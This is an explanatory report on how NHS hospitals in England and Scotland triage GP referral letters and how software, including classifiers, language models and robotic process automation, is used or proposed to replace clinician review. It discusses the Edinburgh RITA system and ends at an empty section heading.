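# Automated triage of NHS hospital referral letters and the removal of human review

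## What happens to a referral letter when it reaches an NHS hospital?

Patients in the National Health Service (NHS) usually reach a hospital specialist through their general practitioner (GP), or family doctor. The GP sends a referral letter asking a specialist to see, test or advise on the patient. At the hospital, a consultant (a senior specialist doctor) or another clinician on the consultant's team traditionally reads the letter and decides what should happen next and how soon. This decision is called triage, and the part of it that chooses the department, clinic or test is called routing. Software can now do some or all of this work, and in some designs it acts before any clinician has read the letter.

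Scottish GPs refer patients through an electronic system called SCI Gateway, while English GPs use the NHS e-Referral Service (e-RS). A national reform in England is now changing who reads the letters and how fast.

### From the GP's screen to the clinic

e-RS is a web platform that NHS England, the national body in charge of the service, supplies to GP practices and hospitals. The standard NHS contract requires GPs to use it for all referrals to hospital outpatient clinics, according to HSSIB's *Electronic patient record systems*, an August 2026 report from the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which investigates risks to patients in England. The GP, or a colleague acting on the GP's instruction, picks a service from a directory, attaches the letter and sends it under a unique booking reference number. Much of the content is free text. HSSIB looked at requests for a specialist's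 advice, which mostly travel through the same system, and found anything from a short typed question to an attachment holding the patient's full clinical record. Specialists told the investigators that they sometimes struggled to work out what the GP was asking.

At the hospital, the referral joins an e-RS worklist, a digital queue for staff. It leaves the queue when someone acts on it, for instance by accepting it or booking an appointment. If nobody acts on it for 180 days, it drops off without warning, because the designers of e-RS wanted to stop long worklists from slowing the service down. *Electronic referrals for ongoing care* (Dresti, 2026), a second HSSIB report, describes referrals that dropped off in this way before anyone had booked the patient in.

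Office staff register the patient on the hospital's patient administration system, which records appointments and waits. Some services let patients book their own first appointment through e-RS, and if no slot is free, the referral goes onto a separate list of "appointment slot issues". NHS England's *National elective access policy* gives hospitals 48 hours to resolve or register these cases, because until then the patient may be missing from the list that staff book from. An administrative error at this stage can delay a patient as much as a bad clinical decision.

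Then a clinician reads the letter. If e-RS is connected to the hospital's electronic patient record, the clinician can review the letter there, but many hospitals have no such connection. HSSIB saw staff moving advice requests between systems by hand, and in some places administrators pasted the text into an email for the specialist. NHS England's April 2026 letter to GPs, *Specialist advice and elective single point of access*, and guidance from the doctors' union, the BMA's *GPCE updated guidance on Advice and Guidance (A&G)* (2026), together give five possible outcomes.

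| Outcome | What happens | Who acts next |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The patient joins the waiting list for an outpatient clinic | Hospital booking staff |
| Straight to test | The hospital arranges a scan or other test without a clinic visit first | The hospital, which also reviews the result |
| Redirection | The letter goes to a more suitable specialty or service | The new service, or the GP if it needs a fresh referral |
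| Advice only | The specialist writes back and the patient stays under the GP's care | The GP |
| Return | The hospital asks for more information before it decides | The GP |

A GP who disagrees can resubmit the referral, according to *Primary Care* (Kinnock, 2026), a health minister's written answer to a parliamentary question.

For patients who need an appointment, waiting-list administrators and booking clerks book by clinical priority first and, among patients of equal priority, by who has waited longest. The urgency that the reader assigned therefore determines the patient's place in the queue. NHS Providers, which represents NHS hospitals, reports that routine first appointments at Northumbria Healthcare typically took four to six months before the trust (an NHS organisation that runs one or more hospitals) reorganised its referrals. A patient wrongly given a low priority may wait that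 long before a specialist looks at the case again. New standards announced in NHS England's *NHS to overhaul patient communications* (July 2026) provide a partial safeguard. Hospitals are to confirm to patients that a specialist has accepted the referral, and then to contact them at least every 12 weeks to ask whether their condition has changed.

### The clock, and the separate route for cancer

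English hospitals measure waiting times with a referral-to-treatment clock. It starts on the day the trust receives the referral or, for referrals through e-RS, on the day the patient uses the booking reference. It stops when treatment begins, or when the hospital tells the patient that a clinician has decided they need no treatment, should only be monitored for a while, or can go back to their GP. A triage decision to answer the referral with advice can therefore take someone off the waiting list, as treatment does. The national standard is that 92% of the people on the list should have waited no more than 18 weeks.

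Most letters about possible cancer follow a separate pathway with its own targets. A GP sends an urgent suspected cancer referral when a patient's symptoms fit the criteria of the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for England. The targets are 28 days from referral to a diagnosis or an all-clear, 62 days from referral to the start of treatment, and 31 days from the decision to treat to the start of treatment.

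The ordinary stream also contains some cancer cases. *Trusts must respond to GP A&G requests within five working days*, in the GP magazine Pulse, reports on NHS England guidance that the magazine obtained. The guidance forbids GPs from using an advice request in place of an urgent cancer referral when the patient clearly meets the NICE criteria. But it encourages them to ask for advice about borderline or uncertain cases, which the specialist can then convert into an urgent cancer referral. So some letters and requests are outside the cancer pathway because the GP was unsure, and the person or software reading them has to notice which ones might be cancer.

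### Advice and guidance, and the single point of access

Advice and guidance, which the NHS introduced in 2015, is a GP's written request for a specialist's opinion, made before or instead of a referral. Its use has grown quickly, partly because it can spare patients a hospital visit. NHS England's *Advice and Guidance* (2025) gives a national average "diversion rate" of 45%, which is roughly the share of requests that do not lead to a hospital referral. Clinicians who spoke to HSSIB mostly liked the service where it worked well, but HSSIB's investigators also linked it to cases of harm.

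Until this year, many hospitals had separate channels for GPs seeking advice and GPs seeking an appointment. The single point of access merges these into one digital route for all advice requests and planned referrals in a specialty, except those for urgent suspected cancer. A consultant-led team reviews each request or referral and chooses the next step. NHS England told providers to have this clinical review running in ten specialties by the start of October 2026, with a named consultant accountable for the response. The guidance describes the review as "multi-professionally delivered", so not everyone on the team has to be a consultant.

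Under the time standards, a hospital has five working days from receiving a routine referral to act on the next step, two for an urgent referral, and five to answer a request for advice. According to Pulse's copy of the guidance, providers should "work towards" these figures, and national officials told HSSIB that the response times were aspirational. In May 2026, most advice requests got a first response within two working days, but about 15% took longer than ten.

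The merger also changes when the waiting-time clock starts. An advice request used to start the clock only if the specialist converted it into a referral, so the days spent waiting for an answer were not counted. Under the new model, Kinnock explained, the clock for a patient who turns out to need treatment runs from the day the request arrived. A request that ends in advice alone, or that the hospital returns for more information, does not start the clock.

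GPs have worried most about losing the power to refer. Their contract for 2026/27 requires them to use advice and guidance before or in place of a planned referral "where clinically appropriate", and some local services treated that as a compulsory first step. In its April letter, NHS England denied any such intention, saying that the threshold for referral is unchanged and that there is no national target for turning referrals away. But Mondaq's *Are NHS Referral Reforms Putting Patient Safety At Risk?* (2026), an article by a law firm, cites a survey by the website GPonline in which 73% of 181 GPs said they had seen a hospital reject a referral inappropriately since April. The sample was small and self-selected, and the GPs were judging their own referrals, so the survey is better evidence of disagreement between GPs and hospitals than of hospital error.

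The October start seems to have been untidy. The plan relied on upgrades to e-RS, and in August HSSIB reported that these were late and that NHS England had cancelled the training for them, citing supplier changes, technical problems and other work. HSSIB recommended a rapid safety evaluation before any further expansion. NHS England's *Single Point of Access in the NHS e-Referral Service sessions* (2026) lists briefings into September on how e-RS would support the model, and states that they were not training. North East London ICB's *SPoA Awareness Sessions*, a notice from the body that plans local health services, refers to "developing" features and to changes from October onwards. TRFT Library and Knowledge Service's *Elective Single Point of Access clinical toolkit* (2026) records that the first practical guide for hospitals, which covers gastroenterology, came out on 20 November, seven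 weeks after the start date. NHS England does not appear to have published how many trusts met the date, or any confirmation that the e-RS upgrades have arrived.

### How much reading there is

Practices sent about 300,000 advice requests in February 2026, twice as many as in April 2022. They sent more than 8.5 million over the three years to the end of 2025. HSSIB heard that a specialist may take about ten minutes to answer a well-written request. Badly written requests take longer. At ten minutes each, February's requests would have taken 50,000 hours, equivalent to about 300 clinicians working full-time for a month. An ordinary referral letter that only needs to be assigned a clinic and an urgency level is probably quicker, because the ten minutes include writing a reply.

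Clinicians do much of this work without scheduled time for it. In a Royal College of Physicians survey that HSSIB cites, 80% of respondents gave advice and guidance as part of their job. Of those, about half had no time set aside for it, and only about a quarter had set time that they thought was enough. National officials told HSSIB that the single point of access would bring "no new resource".

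NHS England's *Ominous signs of winter pressure growing* (2026) puts the waiting list at 7.4 million in August, nearly 42,000 more than in July. NHS England's *NHS elective performance at 5-year high amid record demand* reports that a record number of people are joining the list. It also reports that almost 66% of those on the list in September had waited less than 18 weeks, the best figure for five years but still far below the 92% standard. A trust that has to review every letter within days, using consultants whose timetables have no room for it, has a strong reason to consider software that can read the letters.

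The government is also adding AI triage to the NHS App. Stan (2026), in *NHS App gets AI triage in GBP 10bn tech overhaul*, describes a tool that assesses a patient's symptoms and directs them to a GP, a pharmacy or an emergency department. The government expects it to reach 200,000 patients in its first year and all users by April 2028. This is a different task from triaging referral letters, so good results for one are not evidence for the other. The app can ask patients questions before they have seen a GP, whereas referral triage software has only what the GP wrote after assessing them.

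### How to measure a triage decision

Triage can rate a referral as less urgent than it is (under-triage) or more urgent (over-triage). Under-triage might put a patient with new and worsening seizures in the routine neurology queue. Over-triage might give an urgent slot to someone with stable, long-standing headaches, so a sicker patient waits longer.

Suppose 100 letters arrive and 10 are truly urgent. A program marks 8 of those 10 as urgent, so its sensitivity, the share of truly urgent referrals that it marks as urgent, is 80%. The 2 it misses are under-triaged. It correctly marks 81 of the other 90 letters as non-urgent, so its specificity, the share of non-urgent referrals that it marks as non-urgent, is 90%. The 9 it wrongly marks as urgent are over-triaged. A program can usually raise its sensitivity by marking more letters as urgent, but this lowers its specificity, so neither number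 is very informative on its own.

Overall agreement can mislead even more. The program in this example classifies 89 of 100 letters correctly, but a program that called every letter routine would get 90 right and miss every urgent patient. Kappa corrects for this by measuring how far two readers agree beyond chance. It equals observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by one minus chance agreement, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

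If a consultant marks the 10 urgent letters correctly and the program marks 17 letters urgent (8 rightly and 9 wrongly), they agree on 89 letters in 100. If both had assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed on about 76. Kappa is then (0.89 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76), or about 0.53. For the program that calls every letter routine, observed agreement and chance agreement are both 0.90, so kappa is 0.

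## How does software read a letter, choose a department and book the appointment?

Suppose a GP sends this invented letter to a hospital triage service for joint, bone and muscle problems, which divides its referrals between rheumatology, orthopaedics and physiotherapy:

> Thank you for seeing this 58-year-old woman. For three months she has had pain and swelling in the knuckles of both hands, with an hour of stiffness each morning, and she struggles with buttons. Known OA knees. No fever or weight loss. Blood results attached. She also mentions looser stools since the summer.

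The attachment is a scanned laboratory report showing an antibody common in rheumatoid arthritis, a disease in which the immune system attacks the joints. She needs a rheumatologist fairly soon, because early treatment can prevent permanent joint damage. Her looser stools are a separate problem that none of the three departments deals with, and a lasting change in bowel habit can be a sign of bowel cancer.

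### Collecting the letter and finding the patient

Software connects to e-RS through an application programming interface (API), a fixed set of requests that one program can send to another. NHS Digital's *Receive and review referrals as a service provider* lists the requests in order, with their codes. (NHS Digital, formerly the health service's technology body, is now part of NHS England.) The program first fetches the worklist (A008), then each referral's basic details (A005), all attached files (A042) and a PDF summary of the clinical information (A007).

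A "letter" in e-RS is therefore often a bundle of documents. Some GP systems send structured entries under headings such as medication and allergies. GPs who use the e-RS website instead attach any number of files, each up to 5MB. According to NHS Digital's *Retrieve clinical referral information as a service provider*, a program has to request all of these to be sure of getting everything. One that fetched only the PDF summary would miss this patient's blood results. If another service has already seen the patient, there may be several linked referrals, each with its own documents. GPs can also change the attachments until a hospital-set number of days before the appointment, so a program may be working from an old version.

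The program must then link the referral to the right patient. It checks the patient's details against the Personal Demographics Service, the national database of NHS patients, which also shows whether the patient has died. Next it finds or creates the patient's record on the hospital's system. A wrong match is hard to catch later. The software could read the letter correctly and still book the appointment for another patient with a similar name. A cautious design proceeds only if the NHS number, surname and date of birth all match, and passes any mismatch to office staff.

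### Turning pages into facts

A scanned letter is an image, so optical character recognition software must first convert it into text. Abdel-Hafez, Jones and colleagues (2023) collected 17,378 ear, nose and throat referrals from two Australian health services for *Artificial intelligence in medical referrals triage based on Clinical Prioritization Criteria*. About 7,600 came by fax, 6,000 by email and 3,600 through a structured electronic form. English hospitals avoid much of the need to convert scans because they use e-RS, but GPs can still attach a scan to an electronic referral.

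Conversion can go wrong without any error message. The software may drop a decimal point, or read across the columns of a table and put a result next to the wrong test. Unfamiliar templates cause similar errors. If a practice adopts a form that lists warning signs with a tick-box beside each, a program that ignores the boxes will record every listed sign as present.

The software then picks out the clinical facts. Abdel-Hafez and colleagues used a commercial tool that finds symptoms, diagnoses, medicines, procedures and parts of the body in free text. It gives each finding a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the team kept findings that scored 0.5 or more. From the invented letter, such a tool should extract swollen knuckles, morning stiffness, osteoarthritis of the knees and loose stools, and should record fever and weight loss as absent.

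Negation is a well-known source of error. In "No fever or weight loss", the "no" covers both symptoms. A program that applies it only to the fever will record weight loss, which together with loose stools looks much more like cancer. Some programs lose the "no" altogether because they first delete very common words, and the standard lists of these include "no" and "not". *Systematic literature review and narrative synthesis* (Lim Fung, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) covers ten studies of software that triages referrals and mentions negation detection in only one.

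Abbreviations are another problem. Spasic and Button (2020) point out in *Patient Triage by Topic Modeling of Referral Letters* that "OA" can stand for osteoarthritis, optic atrophy or ocular albinism. They worked with the letters of 576 Welsh patients with knee or hip pain, and wrote their own list of abbreviations because automatic matching was unreliable. They also gave synonyms such as "painkillers" and "analgesics" a shared code so that the software would treat them as the same term.

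### Software that follows fixed rules

Robotic process automation copies the clicks and typing of office staff. It can open e-RS, download a referral, register the patient and file the documents without interpreting the letter. Healthcare Management's *Digital workers help trust beat backlog with speedy appointment booking* reports that registering a referral at South Tyneside and Sunderland used to take up to ten minutes and now takes four. Transformation Partners in Health and Care's *Returning 2,144 clinical hours to the NCL CKD team* describes a similar system for a London kidney service. The system collects and registers referrals and produces the outcome letters to GPs, while clinicians do the triage.

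Fixed rules can also make simple triage decisions if the facts are already in structured fields. NHS Digital's *Using automation to improve the triage and referral management pathway* gives the example of a service that automatically accepts patients of a certain age, sex and area with specified results for blood pressure, obesity and smoking. Staff can read such a rule, and it gives the same answer every time. But it cannot handle the invented letter, where the important facts are in ordinary sentences and a scanned report. A software robot may also stop, or type into the wrong place, if a supplier moves a button or a box on the screen.

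### Classifiers trained on past letters

A classifier is a program that learns to sort letters by using examples already marked with the correct answers, or labels. It can only work with numbers, so the developers first have to convert the text.

The simplest method counts words. It turns each letter into a row of numbers, one for each word in the vocabulary, and discards the order of the words. Developers usually give more weight to unusual words, for instance by multiplying each count by ln(N/n), where N is the number of letters in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. If 9,900 of 10,000 letters contain "patient", its weight is ln(10,000/9,900), or about 0.01. A word found in 100 letters has a weight of about 4.6.

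In *Improving musculoskeletal care with AI enhanced triage through data driven screening*, Maarseveen, Glas and colleagues (2025) used weighted counts of this kind on 8,044 Dutch GP letters to 12 rheumatology clinics. They left out any word that appeared in fewer than 1% of the training letters. This keeps the vocabulary manageable but may well remove the names of rare diseases.

During training, the classifier learns how much each word should raise or lower its score. A simplified classifier for rheumatoid arthritis might note only whether a word is present. It starts from −3.0 and adds 1.4 for "swelling", 1.2 for "stiffness" and 0.9 for "hands". The invented letter contains all three, so its score, z, is 0.5. The formula 1/(1 + e^−z) turns this into a probability of about 0.62. Maarseveen and colleagues combined many small decision trees, a more complex method that also produces a probability.

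A classifier chooses between departments by calculating a score for each one, raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Scores of 3.0 for rheumatology, 1.0 for orthopaedics and 0 for physiotherapy become probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The probabilities always add up to 1 across the listed departments. Gastroenterology is not listed here, so the classifier could not send the patient there, however alarming the bowel symptoms were.

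Letters that raise two problems are hard to classify even when both departments are on the list, because the classifier has to pick one. Spasic and Button avoided this by training a separate yes-or-no classifier for each possible outcome. They needed to because their 576 patients had 944 outcomes between them.

Word counts also treat "swollen" and "swelling" as unrelated. Embeddings address this by representing each word as a list of numbers, often several hundred, with similar lists for words with similar meanings. More recent models also use the surrounding words, so they can distinguish a "tear" in a ligament from a tear in the eye, but many can process only a limited amount of text at once. In *Bespoke Large Language Models for Digital Triage Assistance in Mental Health Care*, Taylor, Kormilitzin and colleagues (2024) used a model with a limit of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words)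 to match patients at an NHS mental health trust to one of five specialist teams. The patients' notes ran from 300 tokens to 50,000. Cutting the invented letter off at the limit could remove the sentence about the patient's bowels if the GP had put a long medical history first. Taylor and colleagues got better results by splitting the notes into segments and combining them, which let them use about 12,000 tokens.

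### Where the labels come from

The easiest labels to obtain are past triage decisions, meaning the clinic and urgency that a clinician gave each letter. A classifier trained on them learns to reproduce those clinicians' decisions, including their mistakes and local habits. If a hospital has usually put a certain kind of patient in the routine queue, the software will usually do the same.

Maarseveen and colleagues used later diagnoses instead. They counted a patient as having rheumatoid arthritis only if the clinic had recorded that diagnosis, started drug treatment for it and followed the patient for at least three months. This is closer to what a triage system should predict, but such labels exist only for patients a specialist saw, so they leave out anyone the hospital turned away.

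Hospital records can be unreliable too. Taylor and colleagues found that the field showing whether a team had accepted a patient was often wrong, so they counted a referral as successful if it was still open after 14 days. They also did not let the model predict rejection, because they feared it would learn to "default to rejection" in a service that clinicians and patients already criticised for passing people from team to team. Lim Fung and colleagues mention a study in which researchers had to correct up to 10% of the labels.

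A classifier will use anything in the text that helps it to predict the label, whether or not it has medical meaning. In the Dutch letters, polite endings such as "collegial regards" were among the 20 strongest signals in the classifier for fibromyalgia, a condition that causes widespread pain. Maarseveen and colleagues suggest that GPs write more formally when they hand over these patients. Even if they are right, a new letter template with a standard ending would remove the signal. A classifier may also learn to associate a physiotherapist's name with physiotherapy if she receives many of the referrals, so both research teams removed clinicians' names from the text. Spasic and Button had to avoid removing names that are part of medical terms, such as "Baker cyst" and "McMurray test".

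### Language models given written criteria

A large language model can triage letters by following a policy that staff write into the prompt, the text it receives with the letter. The model does not need training on the hospital's own past cases.

*Automating the triage of rheumatology outpatient referrals* (Roberts, 2026) gives the full text of two such prompts, tested on 23 models with 20 invented referrals. The simple prompt asked the model to act as an expert rheumatologist and listed five categories, with maximum waits of one day, seven days, one month, three months and twelve months. It told the model to consider each in turn and choose the longest safe wait. The advanced prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning and gave examples, such as septic arthritis (an infected joint) for the one-day category and osteoarthritis for the twelve-month one. It told the model to ignore how much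 pain the patient was in and any psychological or social effects. The advanced prompt brought the weaker models closer to the stronger ones, although some models still under-triaged patients.

Under the advanced prompt, the woman in the invented letter could fit two categories. Poorly controlled inflammatory arthritis means a wait of up to three months, while rheumatoid arthritis with "severe functional impairment" means a wait of up to one month. The GP wrote that she "struggles with buttons". Roberts's prompt does not define "severe", so the model has to classify her impairment without a definition.

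This approach lets people read the policy and argue with it. Many patients would object to a rule that pain should not shorten their wait. With a classifier, the same preference might be hidden in thousands of old decisions. A prompt is also easy to change, which is convenient but risky, because a small, untested edit can affect every letter from the next morning.

Some designs give the model less to decide. Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, built a system for telephone triage, where a nurse decides from a short note whether a caller needs an ambulance, an appointment or only self-care. The language model selects a published guideline and answers its questions one by one, and the first "yes" determines the outcome by a fixed rule. On part of their test set, models that chose the outcome directly had over-triage rates of up to 50%, compared with at most 2% for this design.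 Triage of referral letters is a different task, and a GP's letter may not contain the answers a guideline needs. But the design makes mistakes easier to trace, because a reviewer can find the question the model got wrong.

Language models generally handle negation and unfamiliar layouts better than word counts do. Developers can also prompt them to list every problem in a letter before choosing a department, so that the bowel symptoms at least appear in the output. But a language model can invent a detail that the GP never wrote and present it fluently.

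Hospitals can combine all three kinds of software. A robot might fetch the letter, a language model extract the facts, a classifier estimate the urgency and another robot book the appointment.

### Deciding when the software may act alone

A hospital that wants to automate only part of the work can set a confidence threshold. *GLiDE* (2026), a paper on fast decision models, gives the usual rule: the program acts if its confidence in its chosen answer is at or above the threshold, and otherwise passes the case on. Raising the threshold normally means that the software handles fewer letters and makes fewer mistakes on them. These invented figures for 1,000 letters show the trade:

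| Threshold | Letters automated | Wrong decisions among them | Error rate among them | Letters left for clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 950 | 95 | 10% | 50 |
| 0.80 | 700 | 28 | 4% | 300 |
| 0.95 | 400 | 6 | 1.5% | 600 |
| 0.99 | 150 | 1 | 0.7% | 850 |

Moving the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 prevents 22 wrong decisions but gives clinicians another 300 letters to read. Whether that is worth it depends on what the 22 errors are. Sending a sore knee to orthopaedics instead of physiotherapy wastes an appointment, whereas putting new rheumatoid arthritis in the twelve-month queue can make a patient lose the use of her hands. It also depends on what happens to the letters that the software passes on. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in organisations, points out that the share of deferred cases doesn't measure this. If no clinician has time for the extra 300 letters,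 those patients may wait longer than before.

All this assumes that the confidence score is calibrated, so that, for example, roughly 90% of decisions are right among letters that score about 0.9. If an overconfident program is right only 80% of the time when it scores 0.95, a hospital expecting one error in 20 among those letters will get one in five. Nobody reads these letters, so the hospital may not notice for months. It therefore has to check calibration before it uses the score to decide which letters skip review. The usual method is to take letters not used in training, group them by score and compare each group's average score with the share of correct decisions.

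Developers can lower scores that are too high with a common method called temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. Dividing by 2 in the earlier example lowers the probability for rheumatology from 0.84 to 0.63. Rheumatology still comes first, so rescaling cannot correct a wrong choice. Sharma, Patel and colleagues (2025) note in *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* that rescaling also cannot make up for missing evidence. For example, it cannot supply blood results that the program never fetched.

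A summary figure for calibration can look good mainly because a disease is rare, as with the Brier score of 0.06 that Maarseveen and colleagues report for rheumatoid arthritis. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened, so 0 is perfect. Only about 8% of the patients in their test set had the disease, so a program that gave every letter a probability of 8% would have scored about 0.075.

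Language models also have no obvious source for a confidence score. Developers can ask the model to rate its own confidence, or run the same letter several times and see how often the answers agree. Roberts ran each referral three times and treated three matching answers as high confidence. But a model can give the same wrong answer every time, for example because the prompt is misleading. Sharma and colleagues used published case reports to test how well different scores separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between repeated runs scored 0.584, the model's own probabilities scored 0.760, and a more complex method they developed scored 0.923. They used small models, so the figures may not hold for the best current ones.

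Using a single threshold for every decision is also too crude, because some errors do more harm than others. If a calibrated program calls a letter routine with a confidence of 0.90, there is still a one in ten chance that the patient needs to be seen sooner. Maarseveen and colleagues set a different cut-off for each diagnosis. They flagged possible rheumatoid arthritis at a probability of 0.08, because missing it would do the most harm, and this caught 71% of cases. For osteoarthritis they required 0.50. A hospital could similarly let software raise a patient's urgency on modest evidence but require near certainty before lowering it.

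### Recording the decision and booking the appointment

A program can use the e-RS interface under the identity of a logged-in member of staff, or it can run unattended, with nobody logged in, and identify itself with a digitally signed token. Unattended programs could originally only read from e-RS. Under NHS Digital's automation guidance, last edited in April 2025, they can now also write a triage outcome (A028), but nothing else, provided that the process involves no clinical decision-making. This applies to referrals sent to a triage service and to those waiting with the hospital because no appointment slot was free.

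The program first checks which actions e-RS currently allows for the referral (A029). It uploads any attachments (A020) and then sends the outcome. According to NHS Digital's documentation, an older version of this request, since replaced, contained a code for the decision, comments of up to 2,000 characters and, if the hospital was accepting the patient for later booking, a priority.

The program also had to give the version number of the referral it had read. If the referral had changed since then, e-RS refused the request. The safe response is to read the referral again from the start. A badly designed program might look up the new version number and resend its old decision, which would defeat the purpose of the check. e-RS did not block outcomes for patients who had died, so the program had to check for that itself.

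e-RS logs each unattended action under the system's identity and the name of a "senior responsible person", usually a manager at the hospital. NHS Digital's *End User Organisation responsibilities for accessing the e-Referral Service* warns that the connection will fail if this person leaves or their NHS profile expires. Staff can still open the referrals by hand, but somebody has to notice that the software has stopped.

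Booking an appointment is a separate step from recording an outcome, and software cannot do it through the unattended route. NHS Digital's *Create referrals and bookings as a referrer* lists separate requests for finding appointment slots (A015) and for booking or deferring (A016). After triage, the hospital can also book on its own patient administration system, where a software robot can do a clerk's work. The robot looks for a new-patient rheumatology slot within the time limit, reserves it and sends the patient a letter.

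The robot needs an instruction for when the clinic is full, such as alerting a manager. Without one, it may book the first free slot, five months away, and mark the task as complete, even though the software got the urgency right. Once the woman in the invented letter has her rheumatology appointment, her referral leaves the worklist, so nothing prompts anyone at the hospital to ask about her bowels before she arrives.

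## Which hospitals use it, and does a clinician still read the letters?

No published account describes an NHS hospital where clinicians have stopped reading referral letters. The closest case is a gastroenterology (gut and liver) department in Edinburgh, where from January 2020 software decided what should happen to some patients before a clinician had read their letters. Clinicians checked each decision afterwards, and the local health board now lists the system as abandoned. Most of the other software that NHS hospitals have described does the office work around triage, although a large system that started in North West London this year may do more.

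### RITA in Edinburgh

NHS Lothian, the health board for Edinburgh and the surrounding area, receives about 16,000 new gastroenterology referrals a year, and routine patients were waiting up to 52 weeks. NHS England's *Using intelligent automation to improve the triage and referral management pathway* describes a process with more than 120 possible combinations of outcomes. Staff who checked a sample of letters found that clinicians' decisions varied considerably.

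The consultancy Deloitte worked with the board for three years on Referral Intelligence and Triage Automation (RITA). The software learned from 12,000 past referrals, an average of only about 100 letters per outcome, and the rarer outcomes must have had far fewer. Deloitte itself gives higher figures, with 20,000 letters in *The surprising link between retail and healthcare* and almost 22,000, sent over five years, in *Medicine and machines*. Deloitte does not explain the difference, but the developers may have discarded some letters or counted them at different stages.

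One part of RITA ran in the background at any hour, with nobody logged in. It collected each letter and predicted an urgency and an action, such as "Urgent – Endoscopy Test" (an endoscopy is an examination with a camera on a flexible tube). If the letter met the criteria for automation, RITA recorded the decision in the hospital's patient administration system and started the next step, such as sending the referral to the booking team. This took a few seconds, while an experienced clinician might need four or five minutes. A separate assistant on the clinician's screen helped with replies to GPs, and clinicians used it for 10% to 30% of referrals.

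The board tested the background part in a parallel run from January 2019. Clinicians triaged letters as usual while RITA made its own predictions, and the project team compared the two. A live trial followed in January 2020 on two groups of patients that NHS England describes as low risk. Clinicians reviewed every automated referral after RITA had triaged it. NHS England does not report how soon they reviewed the referrals or how often they changed the outcome. A prompt review could correct a wrong booking before the patient had the wrong test.

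Accounts of the clinician's role also differ. The NHS article *Using AI to improve back office efficiency in the NHS* describes a fictional patient whose consultant sees the urgency RITA suggests and then moves his care forward. Here a clinician is involved before the patient's care changes, so "automated triage" may have meant different things to different people on the project.

Checking every decision also uses up much of the time the software is supposed to save. Deloitte's *Helping doctors with health care solution RITA* estimates that UK doctors spend nearly a million hours reviewing referrals, the work of 500 full-time doctors. Deloitte claims that RITA saves about four minutes of a specialist's time per referral, but a hospital saves that time only on letters that clinicians no longer read. The commercial case for a system like RITA therefore depends on eventually dropping the review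 that protected patients in the trial.

### "Low risk" patients with suspected cancer

According to NHS England, RITA automatically triaged between 40% and 50% of urgent suspected cancer referrals from January 2020. This is hard to reconcile with a trial on low-risk patients, or with Deloitte's claim that RITA cuts the administrative burden of "lower-risk" referrals by about 40% and leaves the higher-risk ones to clinicians.

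"Low risk" probably referred to the decision rather than the disease. If a GP has already marked a letter as urgent suspected cancer, and the software can only confirm the urgency and choose a test, a mistake may give the patient an unsuitable endoscopy. That is unpleasant and takes a slot from someone else, but a specialist team still sees the patient quickly. The danger would be much greater if the software could also downgrade the letter to routine. Lothian's consultants do downgrade some referrals, so RITA could have learned to do the same from their past decisions. NHS England has not published the automation criteria, which would show whether RITA was allowed to downgrade letters.

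It is also possible that the two low-risk groups were other patients and that the cancer referrals came later. But NHS England's cancer figure also dates from January 2020, when the live trial began.

The percentage is weak evidence because NHS England does not give the number of referrals behind it, and one of the two contacts named on its page is a Deloitte manager. The evidence on speed is also weak. NHS England estimates that automation would shorten the pathway for suspected cancer by one to three days, or about 15% of a two-week target, which is roughly two days. Deloitte claims that RITA removed two days on average, which looks like the same estimate presented as a result.

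### What became of RITA

RITA received funding from the AI in Health and Care Award, a national programme that spent more than £100 million on testing medical AI. The plan was to extend RITA to other specialties and other NHS organisations in Scotland and England, and to add information such as test results and patients' other illnesses. Contracts Finder (2023), the government's database of public contracts, lists a £1 million research and evaluation contract with Deloitte that ran from November 2020 to September 2021.

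NHS England's *AI in Health and Care Award winners* lists RITA in phase 4, the group of products nearest to wide use. Every product in that group was due an independent evaluation of its accuracy, safety and value, according to NHS England's *Evaluation for Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Health and Care Award*. NHS England's *Planning and implementing real-world AI evaluations* reports that only 4 of the 13 evaluations had interim results at the time of a review carried out between October 2022 and March 2023. NHS England does not appear to have published any findings on RITA or named a second hospital that used it.

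NHS Lothian's *Freedom of Information* (2025), a reply to a public request, lists the AI tools in clinical use in May 2025. Deloitte is not among the suppliers, and the board said that AI had no part in booking appointments. NHS Lothian's *Freedom of Information* (2026), from February of that year, includes a spreadsheet of 36 AI systems and marks ten of them, including RITA, as "Abandoned". The board gave no date or reason. It listed the other nine as inactive but RITA's activity as "Unknown".

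RITA had probably gone out of use by May 2025. The reason could equally be poor results, the end of the funding or a change of computer system. Without the evaluation, its abandonment does not show that it triaged patients badly.

The 2026 reply also suggests that a health board may know little about its own software. NHS Lothian did not know how its AI systems had been validated before use, and it had no measures to detect any later decline in their performance. It said the systems had not been trained on local patient data, which is hard to reconcile with Deloitte's account of building RITA from GP letters for the Western General Hospital in Edinburgh.

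Lothian's gastroenterologists also used a desktop assistant from NICE, a software company unrelated to the body that writes clinical guidelines. This may be the on-screen part of RITA under its supplier's name, since it did the same job in the same department. According to NICE (2024), the consultant opens a referral, reads it as before and selects an outcome, and the assistant then fills in an email to the GP and updates the hospital record. The company claims that this cut the whole process from 20 minutes to about 10 and reduced unnecessary appointments by 27%. If the first claim is right, hospitals can save a good deal of consultants' time while still having them read the letters.

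NICE expected the children's ear, nose and throat service to adopt the assistant next. Healthcare Improvement Scotland's *Strengthening triage and improving team working to reduce waiting list demand* (2026), the latest account of Lothian's ear, nose and throat service, credits better teamwork and "Active Clinical Referral Triage", rather than the assistant, with reducing unnecessary additions to the waiting list. In this Scottish approach, senior clinicians review the referrals.

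### Robots that register letters for clinicians to read

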